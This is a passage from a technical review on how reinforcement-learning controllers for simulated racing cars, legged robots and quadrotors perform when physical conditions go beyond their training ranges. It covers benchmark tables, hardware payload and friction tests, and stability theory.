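| True-factor | 100 / 90.9 | 99.3 / 89.6 | 100 / 85.3 |

On the Nürburgring, completion rates fell by 7 to 14 percentage points when the cars were outside the training range. The memoryless controller had the largest drop. RMA had the lowest completion rate outside the range, 78%, but it had already failed with 12% of its training cars, so its drop was 10 points.

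Part of the difference between tracks may come from their length, because a longer lap offers more chances to crash. If every 5 km carried the same independent risk, SPARC's 98.1% completion rate at Grand Valley would fall to about 91% over the length of the Nürburgring, close to the measured 89%. The same calculation predicts 68% for the history controller, but its measured rate was 87%, so length can't explain everything. Still, a completion rate is hard to interpret without the length of the test.

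"Outside" also has a looser meaning in this experiment than on the grid. A car can rank as unusual because it combines ordinary features in a rare way, which would make it a case of combinatorial interpolation. There is also no single range whose width could be used to measure how far a kart is from the training cars. The inside scores come from the same cars used in training, so part of the drop may come from testing on unfamiliar cars rather than from crossing an edge.

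An update to the game in March 2025 slightly changed how all cars handle, which allowed an unplanned test. Grooten and colleagues ran controllers trained on the old physics under the new physics at Grand Valley. No setting of the car's own features reproduces this change, so it resembles the gap between a simulator and a real robot. The table gives the percentage of cars that finished.

| Controller | Training cars, old physics | Training cars, new physics | Unusual cars, old physics | Unusual cars, new physics |
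|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 100 | 89.1 | 93.2 | 74.8 |
| History | 99.3 | 89.3 | 94.2 | 72.8 |
| RMA | 99.3 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 81.6 |
| SPARC | 100 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 97.1 |
| True-factor | 100 | 99.8 | 93.2 | 91.3 |

Three of the controllers lost far more with both changes together than the sum of their losses with each change alone. The memoryless controller lost 7 points with unusual cars and 11 with the new physics, but 25 with both. RMA lost 4 points with each change and 18 with both. SPARC lost only 3 with both. The percentages match whole-number counts out of 412 and 103 cars, so they seem to come from one training run per controller, and another run might rank the methods differently. Still, the pattern agrees with what Usaratniwart and colleagues found on their grids.

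### Wind, gravity and string length

Grooten and colleagues also tested three simulated walking robots in horizontal and vertical wind, over a range twice as wide as the training range. On HalfCheetah, the average return in winds outside the training range was 10,018 for SPARC, 9,034 for RMA and 5,725 for the memoryless controller, which had a standard deviation of about 3,600 across five training runs. On Hopper, the four controllers without the true wind values scored within 100 points of one another. On Walker2d, the memoryless controller scored 2,496, almost equal to SPARC's 2,528, while the history controller scored 1,535, so access to past observations doesn't reliably help.

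These returns show which controller did best outside the range, but not how far each one's return fell, because Grooten and colleagues show returns inside the range only as colors on a map. A stronger wind doesn't always make the task harder. On the maps, Walker2d's returns were highest along a band of settings where the wind pushes the robot forward, an effect like the one in MountainCar.

Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025) reported scores inside and outside the training ranges in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*. Their method, DALI, builds on DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and trains a controller on the model's predictions. DALI adds a network that infers the current factors from recent observations and actions. The network learns by predicting the next observation, so unlike SPARC, DALI doesn't require the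 factors' true values.

The experiments used two tasks, Ball-in-Cup and Walker. In Ball-in-Cup, the controller must move a cup to swing a ball on a string and catch it. Training drew gravity from 4.9 to 14.7 m/s² and string length from 0.15 to 0.45 m. Tests outside those ranges extended gravity to between 0.98 and 19.6 m/s² and string length to between 0.03 and 0.6 m. In Walker, a two-legged robot must walk under the same range of gravity. Its motors had 0.5 to 1.5 times their normal strength in training and 0.1 to 2 times in testing.

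The "mixed" regime tests single-factor extrapolation. The table gives scaled returns for controllers that receive positions and speeds as numbers instead of images. Each score averages the middle half of the results, and values near 1 are best. The DALI rows show the best variant for each task.

| Task | Controller | Inside | One factor outside | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-in-Cup | plain randomization | 0.92–0.95 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
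| Ball-in-Cup | DALI | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Ball-in-Cup | true-factor | 0.92–0.95 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Walker | plain randomization | 0.94–0.97 | – | 0.75 |
| Walker | DALI | 0.97 | – | 0.78 |
| Walker | true-factor | 0.94–0.97 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

On both tasks, the methods perform almost equally well inside the training range. Outside it, plain randomization keeps about four fifths of its score on Walker but about one fifth on Ball-in-Cup. Testing only inside the range would not have revealed this difference.

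On both Walker and the ball task, every factor runs from about 50 to 150% of its default in training and from 10 to 200% in testing. These identical proportions contradict Röder and colleagues' suggestion that Walker was easier because its test values for motor strength were closer to the training range than those for string length. The difference in difficulty must come from the tasks themselves, or from what the controllers learned on them. Röder and colleagues also point out that a weaker motor simply scales down the walker's joint forces, whereas gravity and string length jointly change the timing of the ball's swing.

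When both factors were outside their ranges, scores were probably lower than the 0.20 to 0.37 in the last column. That column pools runs in which both factors varied with runs in which one varied and the other stayed at its default. If the single-factor runs scored close to the 0.45 to 0.68 in the middle column, they raised the pooled scores.

The column also pools values below the range with values above it, which may not be equally far outside. Measured in range widths, the lower tests reach δ = 0.4 and the upper ones 0.5. But the timing of a swing depends on the ratio of string length to gravity, which is a reason to measure distance on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the lower tests reach 1.5 widths past the edge and the upper ones only 0.3. A sweep over string length would show whether the failures come mainly from very short strings. Some of those settings may also be impossible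 for any controller, and nobody trained a specialist to check whether a ball on a 3 cm string can be caught.

### Controllers that know the true values

Beyond the edge, the true-factor controller often did worse than other controllers, even though it doesn't have to infer anything. On Grand Valley it was the fastest of the five inside the training set and finished with every car, but it finished with the fewest unusual cars. On Catalunya Rallycross it failed to finish with about 15% of the unusual cars, while the memoryless controller finished with all of them. Its return on HalfCheetah in strong winds was 7,821, well below SPARC's, and in Ball-in-Cup it scored 0.28 to DALI's 0.37. Röder and colleagues suspect that such controllers overfit to the factor values they receive in training.

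There are exceptions. The true-factor controller had the highest return on Hopper, 1,710 against at most 1,367 for the others, and completed the Nürburgring with slightly more of the unusual cars than SPARC did. When Röder and colleagues trained controllers on camera images instead of numbers, a true-factor controller did best on Walker outside the range. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) calls simply adding the true values to a controller's inputs "no silver bullet", and the racing and wind results support that.

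Giving a controller the values can also hurt its performance without any extrapolation. *Dynamic Context Scheduling* (Mráz and Biedenkapp, 2026) varied the position of a payload along the body of a simulated walker. Controllers that received the position finished with a score of 31, against 92 for those that didn't. With a payload on a racing car, the corresponding scores were −86 and 104. These scores average over positions inside and outside the training range, but a score of −86 means that the controller couldn't drive at all. On CartPole, receiving the pole length raised the score slightly, from 410 to 429.

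Controllers with and without a factor's true values can score about the same even when the factor matters, because the states they visit may already reveal it. In *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026) let an agent move at random on a small grid where a hidden wind pushed it towards one side. At positions spread evenly over the grid, knowing the wind would have improved predictions of the next step by 0.87 nats, a unit of information. At the positions the agent visited, it would have improved them by only 0.08 nats, largely because the agent had already drifted downwind and its position revealed the wind. When they moved the agent to a random position every two steps, the improvement from knowing the wind rose to 0.72 nats.

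The memoryless controller in the wind tests may have had similar clues, since a robot's speed and lean partly reveal the wind. Smirnov and colleagues trained no controllers and measured only single-step prediction, so we can only guess how much this mattered for Walker2d.

### Equal distances, unequal losses

The next table compares plain randomization, without true values or an added adaptation network, across the tests that report both sides of the edge.

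| Test | Farthest distance past the edge (δ) | Measure | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car with variable power and mass | 0.5 | settings finished | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| Unusual cars, Nürburgring | not defined | cars finished | 95.9% | 81.9% |
| Walker | 0.5 | scaled return | 0.94–0.97 | 0.75 |
| Ball-in-Cup | 0.5 | scaled return | 0.92–0.95 | 0.20 |

At the same maximum distance, the loss ranges from about one percentage point to four fifths of the score. The measures differ, and a controller can slow down without its completion rate falling, but the racing controllers' lap times also barely changed. Walker and Ball-in-Cup were also tested as low as 10% of the default, while the car's power and mass never fell below 50%. That could explain why the car did better than the other two, but not why Walker and Ball-in-Cup differ so much. Distance in range widths is useful for describing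 a test, but on this evidence it doesn't predict the result.

A low score outside the range is also hard to interpret without the score inside. Röder and colleagues tested a four-legged robot with the same ranges as Walker, and plain randomization scored 0.22 outside them. They don't report its score inside the ranges, so the robot may have lost most of its ability at the edge or may never have walked well.

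*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks where controllers can fail even inside their training ranges. In some of them, a hidden switch reverses the effect of every motor command, so a controller that doesn't know its position can't choose the right direction. Controllers trained with plain randomization scored 0.41 on tasks with such conflicts and 0.71 on tasks where one controller can handle all the settings. Controllers that received the true settings scored 0.74 and 0.71, respectively. These scores combine tests inside and outside the ranges, so the 0.41 doesn't measure extrapolation alone.

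An older experiment avoids the problem of physical difficulty almost entirely. In *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019) trained controllers to balance the pole in CartPole from images, varying only the background color. A specialist for a dark gray background should do about as well as one for light gray, unless the background hides the cart, so nearly all of any drop in performance comes from the controller. One controller trained with random colors from half of the possible range. Another trained on white alone, with a penalty (a form of regularization) whenever a background color from that range changed its internal response to the same scene. The controller trained with the penalty did consistently better inside the color range, but both did badly on darker grays outside it.

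### Longer training can make the outside worse

The tolerance limit can also move during training. Mráz and Biedenkapp trained CartPole controllers on seven pole lengths from 0.35 to 0.75 m and regularly tested them on much longer poles, from 0.92 to 1.32 m (δ = 0.4 to 1.4). Scores on the long poles peaked early, dropped around the middle of training and recovered poorly as the controllers specialized in the training lengths. The training objective does not penalize such a drop. The effect was much weaker for the walker and the racing car.

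Changing the pole length within each episode, instead of only between episodes, reduced the drop. For controllers that weren't given the pole length, the best of these schedules raised the average final score across all test lengths from 410 to 463. But Mráz and Biedenkapp picked that schedule from many by its score on those same test lengths, so some of the gain is probably luck.

Stopping training early would be a simpler remedy, but only tests on long poles reveal when to stop. Grooten and colleagues chose which version of each racing controller to keep by testing it on three settings inside the training range, which can't detect a loss of performance outside that range. Choosing by scores from outside the range would detect the loss, but settings used to choose a controller are no longer a fair test of it under unseen conditions. Mráz and Biedenkapp therefore compare controllers at the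 end of training, even where an earlier version had done better.

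## What happens when real robots go beyond their ranges?

Results on hardware vary as widely as they do in simulation. Some controllers fail every trial outside their training range, while others carry nearly three times the heaviest load they trained with.

### A heavy load and an oiled floor

Dai and colleagues report the clearest recent failure. Their robot, a TRON 1, weighs about 19 kg and walks on two legs that end in points instead of flat feet, so small changes in weight or grip can upset its balance. They trained a controller with payloads of −1 to 3 kg and friction coefficients of 0.4 to 1.2, then tested it with 15 kg on the robot's torso, about 80% of the robot's weight, and on slippery ground.

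They first ran these tests in MuJoCo, a different simulator from the one used for training. The robot received a new speed and direction every 10 seconds for 1,000 seconds. The score is the percentage of those 100 segments it completed without failing. The table gives averages over three training runs for five controllers.

| Controller | Training conditions | 15 kg payload | Friction of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
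| Narrow-range | −1 to 3 kg, friction 0.4–1.2 | 3.3% | 53.7% |
| Wide-range | −1 to 20 kg, friction 0.05–1.5 | 0% | 0% |
| RMA | same wide ranges | 70.0% | 94.7% |
| Identified | payload and friction estimated from test data | 96.0% | 0% |
| Adapted | narrow ranges, then retrained using test data | 97.3% | 98.7% |

The wide-range controller scored zero even though both test conditions lay inside its training ranges. It had learned to stay stable across those ranges by crouching so low that it walked on its knees, which Dai and colleagues counted as failure because they required upright walking. The controller might have ranked near the top if they had tested only whether the robot stayed balanced.

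The identified controller failed on the slippery floor for a different reason. Dai and colleagues fitted the payload and friction to recorded motion and trained the controller only at the fitted values, but the fit gave a friction coefficient of 0.89 when the true value was 0.25. The controller did worse than the narrow-range one, which had trained on friction as low as 0.4, closer to the true value.

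The adapted controller can serve as the specialist in this comparison. With the heavy load, the robot toppled backward soon after starting when it used the narrow-range controller. Its motors were strong enough, because the adapted controller carried the same load with slightly less torque (a root-mean-square value of 28 newton-meters, against 31), although Dai and colleagues attribute the fall to a lack of torque. The gap between the two controllers is 94 percentage points with the payload and 45 on the slippery floor, so most of the failures came from what the narrow-range controller had learned.

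On the physical robot, Dai and colleagues ran five trials with the 15 kg load and five on an oil-coated plastic sheet. The narrow-range controller failed every time. Under the load, the robot's body sagged and its steps became irregular. For each condition, they collected about 30 minutes of data, trained a model of the robot's motion on it and retrained the controller inside that model. The adapted controller succeeded in 80% of the trials with the load and all of those on the oil. They didn't test the other three controllers on hardware, so they observed the crouching gait and the friction error only in simulation.

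The oiled sheet may have been a more difficult test than the simulated floor. If each hardware trial had the same 53.7% chance of success as a simulated segment, the probability of five failures in a row would be about 2%. The sheet's friction coefficient may have been below 0.25, or the trials may have lasted longer than 10 seconds. Dai and colleagues report neither the coefficient nor the trial length.

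### A quadruped that trained without randomization

An older experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained controllers for a four-legged robot, the Unitree Laikago, in simulation with every physical factor fixed at its default value. The controllers worked on the real robot without further training. The team then made the conditions harder until the robot fell. A controller passed if it kept the robot balanced for more than 10 seconds, even if the robot did not follow the commanded speed.

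The table shows the most extreme values the controllers tolerated. Diagonally opposite legs swing together in a trot, while legs on the same side swing together in a pace. The simulated values are means and standard deviations over three trained controllers per gait.

| Factor | Trot, simulated | Trot, real | Pace, simulated | Pace, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added mass | 9 ± 3 kg | 10 kg | 20 ± 3 kg | 8 kg |
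| Delay | 17 ± 1 ms | 16 ms | 17 ± 1 ms | 16 ms |
| Uphill slope | 11 ± 1° | 4° | 13 ± 1° | 4° |
| Downhill slope | 6° | 6° | 11° | 6° |

The real robot carried 8 to 10 kg, although its controllers had never trained with any added mass. A controller can therefore tolerate a large change in a parameter that was never varied in training. Except for delay, the limits found in simulation predicted the real ones poorly. The simulated robot carried about twice as much when pacing as when trotting, but the real robot carried less when pacing. With both gaits, the steepest uphill slope the real robot could climb was far gentler than in simulation.

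The best evidence that randomization can extend a controller's limit past the training range comes from tests of delay. Without randomization, the controllers failed when the delay exceeded about 17 ms. Xie and colleagues then trained a controller with delays of up to 20 ms and changed nothing else. It coped with 32 ms, or 0.6 range widths past the edge, both in simulation and on the robot. The robot didn't need this tolerance for ordinary use, since its delay was typically below 4 ms.

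Randomizing several factors at once had mixed effects. Xie and colleagues varied mass by 20% in either direction, along with inertia, motor stiffness and delay, in two controllers with deliberately worse designs. One, a pacing controller, didn't receive the body's velocity as an input. In simulation, randomization raised its delay limit from 12 to 38 ms but lowered its limits for added mass from 18 to 9 kg and for a sideways push from 22 to 13 newtons. The other, a trotting controller, had stiff motor settings. Its delay limit rose from 17 to 41 ms, but its mass limit fell from 18 to 8 kg and its downhill limit from 5° to 1°. That 18 kg figure has a standard deviation of 12 kg, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

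The loss of tolerance to mass is surprising, because mass was one of the randomized factors. Xie and colleagues suspect that the controllers became cautious to handle delays the robot would never have. That is plausible, but all four factors varied together, so the comparison can't show which one caused the loss.

Neither controller worked on the real robot, with or without randomization. The one without velocity input drifted sideways and fell. The stiff one had trouble when a foot touched the ground at an unexpected moment. A soft motor setting lets the ground push the joint away from its target angle, while a stiff setting pushes back harder to reach that angle. Xie and colleagues conclude that such design choices can matter more than randomization. This also means their result conflicts less with Dai's. The robots had different numbers of legs, the controllers had different inputs, and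 a 15 kg load is well above anything the real Laikago carried.

### Heavier loads on newer quadrupeds

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CARO*, came close to measuring a tolerance limit on hardware. They trained two controllers for a four-legged Lite3 robot with −1 to 3 kg of added mass. The plain controller receives ordinary sensor readings, and the other, CARO, also receives a running estimate of the mismatch between the joints' actual motion and what a simple model of the robot predicts. They then raised the load in 0.5 kg steps until the robot could no longer finish its walk. The robot fell at 6.5 kg with the plain controller but still walked steadily at 8.5 kg with CARO.

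So even plain randomization kept this robot walking up to about twice the heaviest training load. Simulations suggest that performance worsens sharply not far beyond that load. Yang and colleagues tested body masses up to three times the normal 5.6 kg on five kinds of terrain, four of which were new to the controllers. With 8.4 kg added, the plain controller covered 10 meters without falling in 1% of episodes, and CARO did so in 87%. With 11.2 kg added, the rates were 0% and 65%.

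*HORIZON* (Bai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained a baseline controller for a Unitree Go2 with body masses scaled between 0.9 and 1.1 times normal. The real robot could barely keep its balance with a 3 kg iron ball attached, and heavier or combined loads made it even less stable. This controller has much less margin than Yang's plain one, although both were trained with ordinary randomization. Part of the difference may come from the load, which Bai and colleagues describe as dynamic, because a moving load also disturbs the robot's balance.

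In Ren and colleagues' LOAD experiments, the width of the beam mattered as much as the load. The Go2 carried at most 6 kg on one side when crossing a 10 cm beam, compared with 9 kg on a 15 cm beam. With a version of the controller that did not explicitly estimate the load, the robot carried at most 6 kg on the wider beam and crossed the narrower one only when unloaded.

A load inside the range can also make a controller fail. Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained a Go2 controller with changes in trunk mass of −3 to 7 kg, yet the real robot failed with a 5 kg load when they turned off adaptation. The controller takes a description of the robot as an input, and without adaptation that description was of an unloaded Go2, so the mass was wrong. The failure shows that a trained range offers little protection when a controller relies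 on false information about where in that range the robot is. It doesn't show that plain randomization is unreliable at 5 kg.

### Quadrotors and changes that no range covers

The widest hardware test of a single controller used quadrotors. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained one small network with memory to fly many different designs. They sampled 1,000 simulated quadrotors with masses from 0.02 to 5 kg and thrust-to-weight ratios from 1.5 to 5. This ratio is maximum thrust divided by weight, and it must exceed 1 for the craft to take off. The controller then flew ten real quadrotors with masses from 0.032 to 2.4 kg.

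Most of these tests were interpolation. Eschmann and colleagues give thrust-to-weight ratios for four of the ten real craft, and all four lie between about 1.75 and 3.9. They also count the other features of nine of the ten as within the training distribution. In one test, they hung 1.2 kg of water bottles on a 1.2 kg craft, which could still hover even though the load, counting the battery, slightly exceeded the manufacturer's rated payload. If the craft's listed ratio of about 3.2 applies without the bottles, doubling the weight would have lowered the ratio to 1.6, just above the bottom of the training range.

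The one large numerical extrapolation was in another simulator. Its standard quadrotor has a thrust-to-weight ratio of about 12, which exceeds the training maximum by twice the width of the training range. The controller kept the craft stable and followed fast paths, but with a substantial error in height. When Eschmann and colleagues capped the same craft's ratio at 5, it tracked the paths very well. This ties the height error to the thrust-to-weight ratio, the one factor that was out of range, rather than to the change of simulator.

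Some of the real quadrotors differed from the simulated ones in ways that no training range covered. One had a flexible frame, although every simulated frame was rigid. Another flew with a mixture of two-blade and three-blade propellers, although each simulated craft had four identical ones. The controller handled both. It had more trouble with several craft that bobbed up and down, apparently because their velocity readings arrived late. Training had used exact, immediate readings, and adding a delay of 10 to 30 ms to them in simulation reproduced the bobbing. Eschmann and colleagues concluded that such differences in kind between simulation and reality matter much more than errors in the physical parameters.

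Legged robots have had less success with changes of this sort. The Go2 baseline from Bai and colleagues couldn't stay balanced when they locked its front knees, and couldn't walk forward when they lengthened its lower legs by 15 cm. Yang and colleagues dropped the Lite3 from a platform 0.2 meters high, three times with each controller. The plain controller fell every time and CARO landed safely every time, although neither had trained on drops. None of these changes can be measured as a distance beyond the training ranges, because the randomized parameters didn't include them.

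### Why the distances don't compare

The table lists the main tests that went beyond a stated range. All but the last were run on hardware. The distance δ is in widths of the training range, as before.

| Test | Factor | Training range | Test value | δ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, narrow-range | payload | −1 to 3 kg | 15 kg | 3.0 | failed every trial |
| Dai and colleagues, narrow-range | friction | 0.4–1.2 | oiled sheet | unknown | failed every trial |
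| Yang and colleagues, plain | added mass | −1 to 3 kg | 6.5 kg | 0.9 | fell |
| Yang and colleagues, CARO | added mass | −1 to 3 kg | 8.5 kg | 1.4 | walked |
| Bai and colleagues, baseline | mass | 0.9–1.1 times normal | 3 kg ball | about 0.5 or more | barely balanced |
| Ren and colleagues, 15 cm beam | payload | 0 to 8 kg | 9 kg on one side | 0.1 | crossed |
| Ren and colleagues, 15 cm beam | payload | 0 to 8 kg | 11 kg spread evenly | 0.4 | crossed |
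| Xie and colleagues, trot | added mass | none | 10 kg | undefined | stayed balanced |
| Xie and colleagues, delay only | delay | 0 to 20 ms | 32 ms | 0.6 | stayed balanced |
| Eschmann and colleagues, simulated | thrust-to-weight | 1.5–5 | about 12 | 2.0 | flew with a height error |

As in simulation, δ doesn't rank the tests by difficulty. The 15 kg load lies three range widths outside Dai's narrow training range but inside the wide one. For a controller trained without randomization, the range width is zero, so δ is undefined.

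Some factors also have a natural lower limit. Friction can't fall below zero, which is only half a width below Dai's narrow range (δ = 0.5). No robot could walk without friction, so it must fail before friction falls that far. Payload has no such limit nearby, and the adapted robot walked with a load at δ = 3, so half a width is a fairly modest distance for payload.

Physical units describe each change better than δ does, but they don't show how much added weight is equivalent to a given loss of grip. Going from the edge of the range to the test value raised the combined weight of Dai's robot and its load from 22 to 34 kg, an increase of 55%. In the simulated friction test, the coefficient fell from 0.4 to 0.25, so a leg could push at no more than about 14 degrees from the vertical before the foot slid, down from about 22. A delay in milliseconds is even harder to compare, because its effect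 depends on how fast the robot is moving.

A single physical change can also move several factors at once. Yang and colleagues hung 2.5 kg on one side of the Lite3, which is within the training range for mass. The plain controller leaned towards the load and veered off course, while CARO walked straight. Training had shifted the center of mass sideways by up to 3 cm. If the load's center was 10 cm from the middle of the 5.6 kg body, it shifted the combined center of mass by about 3.1 cm, slightly outside that range.

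The distance for the Go2's iron ball depends on whether the ball's mass is compared with that of the whole robot or only the trunk. Three kilograms is about 19% of the whole robot's 15.7 kg, which gives δ = 0.45. The trunk, which carries the ball, weighs less than the whole robot, so using its mass would give a greater distance.

### What few trials and fear of damage leave unmeasured

Hardware tests are small because each fall can break the robot. At 95% confidence, five failures in five trials are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 45%, and four successes in five with anything from 28% to over 99%. The improvement that Dai and colleagues found after adaptation is large enough that luck is unlikely to explain it, but the figures of 80% and 100% are rough estimates, and the three safe landings with CARO give an even rougher one.

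Most hardware tests also use only one or two values of a factor. Dai and colleagues tested the robot with 15 kg but report no trials between that and 3 kg, the edge of the training range. Their five failures therefore can't show whether the narrow-range controller's performance declined gradually or abruptly.

Yang's stepwise test gives more information about where the failure occurs, but it ends at the first fall. Suppose a controller had a 90% chance of finishing at every load. Over ten loads, it would still have a 65% chance of falling at least once, and the test would record the load at that first fall as the controller's limit. Repeating the whole test several times would distinguish bad luck from a real limit, but it would also cause more falls.

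Fear of damage also restricts which controllers and robots people test. Xie and colleagues put only one of their three controllers for each gait on the robot. When pacing, the real robot carried 8 kg, far below the 20 ± 3 kg in simulation. The gap is probably due to an error in the simulator, but testing one controller isn't enough to measure how much real limits vary between training runs. Eschmann and colleagues pushed five of their smaller quadrotors to the fastest paths they could follow, but held back with the larger ones to avoid crashes, so the top speeds for the larger ones are only lower bounds. Ren and colleagues likewise list the heaviest loads that the Go2 carried successfully, without saying how many attempts each took.

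A controller with a low success rate can still produce a successful demonstration. *TACT-ful* (2026) includes pictures of a real humanoid walking with a 20 kg backpack. In simulation on rough terrain, the same method succeeded in about 37% of attempts with 20 kg on the pelvis, a load the paper describes as near the boundary of its training distribution. The hardware demonstration was separate and may have been easier, but even at a 37% success rate, five attempts would produce at least one good walk about 90% of the time.

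## Why is the decline gradual in some cases and abrupt in others?

A controller corrects its errors dozens of times a second. As long as each correction shrinks the error, a change in load or grip usually reduces speed or accuracy only slightly, as with the racing cars whose lap times worsened by about 1%. If the corrections stop shrinking the error, it grows until the robot falls, which may be what happened to Dai's robot under its 15 kg load. The point at which errors start to grow depends on the physics and the controller, and the edge of the training range has no direct effect on it.

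### Why a small change can cost little

The argument for gradual decline relies on the simulation lemma, a theorem that Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace to Kearns and Singh (2002). It bounds how much one controller's return can differ between two worlds, such as a simulation at the edge of the training range and another slightly past it.

The lemma uses a discounted return, in which a reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times its face value. Each step's reward lies between 0 and Rmax. With γ = 0.99 and Rmax = 1, the highest possible return is 1/(1 − γ) = 100. Let ε be the most that the change in physics can alter the probability of any outcome of a single step (the total variation distance). Then

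change in return ≤ γ · ε · Rmax / (1 − γ)²

The bound holds because, in one step, at most a share ε of the probability moves to different next states, and the returns from any two states differ by at most Rmax/(1 − γ). Each step therefore contributes at most γ · ε · Rmax/(1 − γ) to the difference in return, and summing the discounted contributions of all steps multiplies this by 1/(1 − γ).

Lobel and Parr noticed that this proof adds another ε of misplaced probability at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 1. Their corrected formula, for Rmax = 1, is 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)). The table compares it with the original formula for γ = 0.99.

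| ε | Loss allowed by the original lemma | Loss allowed by the corrected formula | Average time to a fall in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 200 s |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 20 s |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 | 2 s |
| 0.1 | more than 100 | 90.8 | 0.2 s |

For small ε, doubling the change in physics roughly doubles the possible loss. At ε = 0.01, the original lemma allows a loss of 99 points out of 100, so it rules out almost nothing. The corrected formula still rules out a total loss, and no general bound can be lower, because Lobel and Parr found a pair of worlds where the loss exactly equals the bound. In one world, every step earns a reward of 1. In the other, each step has a probability ε of leading to a state with no reward and no exit, much like a fall. The last column gives the average time before reaching that state at 50 steps per second.

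The lemma bounds how much one controller's performance can differ between two worlds. Lobel and Parr also show that a controller that is optimal in the first world falls short of the best controller in the second by at most twice that bound. At ε = 0.001, a controller specialized for the second world could therefore outscore it there by at most 18 points.

These guarantees are hard to use for robots because total variation ignores how far apart two outcomes are. In a simulator without randomness, adding one gram moves the next state slightly, so the old and new outcomes never coincide and ε is 1. With Gaussian noise, ε is about 0.4 times the shift in the next state divided by the noise's standard deviation. Keeping ε at 0.001 therefore requires a shift of at most 1/400 of that standard deviation.

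It makes more sense to measure how far the state moves, but then the loss depends on whether nearby motions stay close together. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) analyzes this for a small gap between two motions that grows by a factor of e^λ per step. If λ is less than −log γ, discounting outweighs the growth, and the change in return is at most proportional to the initial gap. With γ = 0.99, this requires the gap to grow by less than about 1% per step. For faster growth, the bound weakens and is proportional to the initial gap raised to the power −log γ / λ. If the gap doubles every 14 steps, that power is about 0.2, and making the initial gap 1,000 times smaller lowers the bound only fourfold.

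Wang and colleagues then measured the return while changing a controller's network parameters in tiny steps. For an inverted pendulum, the plotted return was almost a straight line. For a two-link acrobot and a hopper it was jagged at γ = 0.99, although the hopper's was nearly straight at γ = 0.8. They changed the controller and not the robot's physics, but a different mass disturbs the motion at every step, so the same growth should amplify that disturbance. Their networks also had random parameters, whereas a trained walking controller keeps pulling the robot back to its gait. This holds nearby motions together, so the return may change much more smoothly.

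### A controller with a hidden threshold

A system with a single number x can show how the decline becomes abrupt. Let x be how far a robot leans. Without correction, the lean grows by 20% per step. The controller pushes back in proportion to the lean, and the factor b is how strongly the push acts:

x′ = 1.2x − b·x = (1.2 − b)·x

Training draws b from 0.5 to 1.5. The cost is the sum of the squared leans over all steps, starting from x = 1. This is a geometric series, which adds up to

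cost = 1 / (1 − (1.2 − b)²)

as long as 1.2 − b lies between −1 and 1. Otherwise the lean never dies away and the cost is infinite.

| b | Lean is multiplied each step by | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | infinite |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 5.26 |
| 0.5 (lower edge) | 0.7 | 1.96 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 (upper edge) | −0.3 | 1.10 |
| 2.0 | −0.8 | 2.78 |
| 2.1 | −0.9 | 5.26 |
| 2.2 | −1.0 | infinite |

The cost does not change abruptly at either edge of the training range. At the upper edge it rises so slowly that linear extrapolation from there predicts a cost of about 1.6 at b = 2.2, where the true cost is infinite. A tester who stopped at b = 2.0 would report a gradual decline.

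The margins on the two sides also differ. The training range is one unit wide, so the upper limit lies 0.7 widths past its edge and the lower limit only 0.3. As a ratio, however, the lower margin is larger, because b can fall by a factor of 2.5 from the lower edge but rise by a factor of only about 1.5 from the upper edge. If b is too high, each push would overshoot and the robot would rock from side to side with growing swings, whereas if b is too low, it would topple slowly to one side.

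Close to the limit, a short test can end before the controller fails. At 50 steps per second and b = 2.3, a lean of 1 degree grows past 45 degrees in 0.8 seconds. At b = 2.21 this takes almost 8 seconds, so the controller would pass a five-second test.

So far the push has been as large as the lean. If it is k times as large, the limits become 0.2/k and 2.2/k. The average cost over the training range is lowest at k ≈ 1.13, where the upper limit is 1.95. Two controllers with almost the same average training cost can have very different upper limits. Gains of 0.9 and 1.3 have average costs of 1.25 and 1.22, but the first controller works up to 2.44, or 0.94 widths past the edge of the training range, and the second only up to 1.69, or 0.19 widths past it.

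Changing a different factor can also move the limit. If the controller with k = 1 acts on the lean measured one step earlier, the system is stable only for b between 0.2 and 1. This one-step delay, 20 milliseconds at this speed, would make the controller fail on the upper half of its training range.

### Why two changes can be worse than one

Pasdar and Yaghmaie (2026), in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, study the general version of this problem, in which the state is a list of numbers and one linear controller has to work on every sampled system. If the controller can't stabilize one of the systems, the cost for that system is infinite, and so is the average. The best controller must therefore stabilize all of them. Ordinary reinforcement learning lacks this protection because the penalty for a fall is finite.

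A controller that is stable at the edge of its training range remains stable if the physics changes by a small enough amount, so it keeps working for some distance beyond the range. But the theory sets no minimum for that distance.

Pasdar and Yaghmaie's example is an inverted pendulum whose mass m and length l each vary by 25% around 1. Gravity tips the pendulum with a torque of 10·m·l per radian of lean, so the controller's gain, its corrective torque per radian, must be larger than 10·m·l. The heaviest and longest pendulum in the training range needs a gain of more than 15.6. One of their algorithm's starting controllers has a gain of 16, so it can hold the pendulum up only while m·l is below 1.6.

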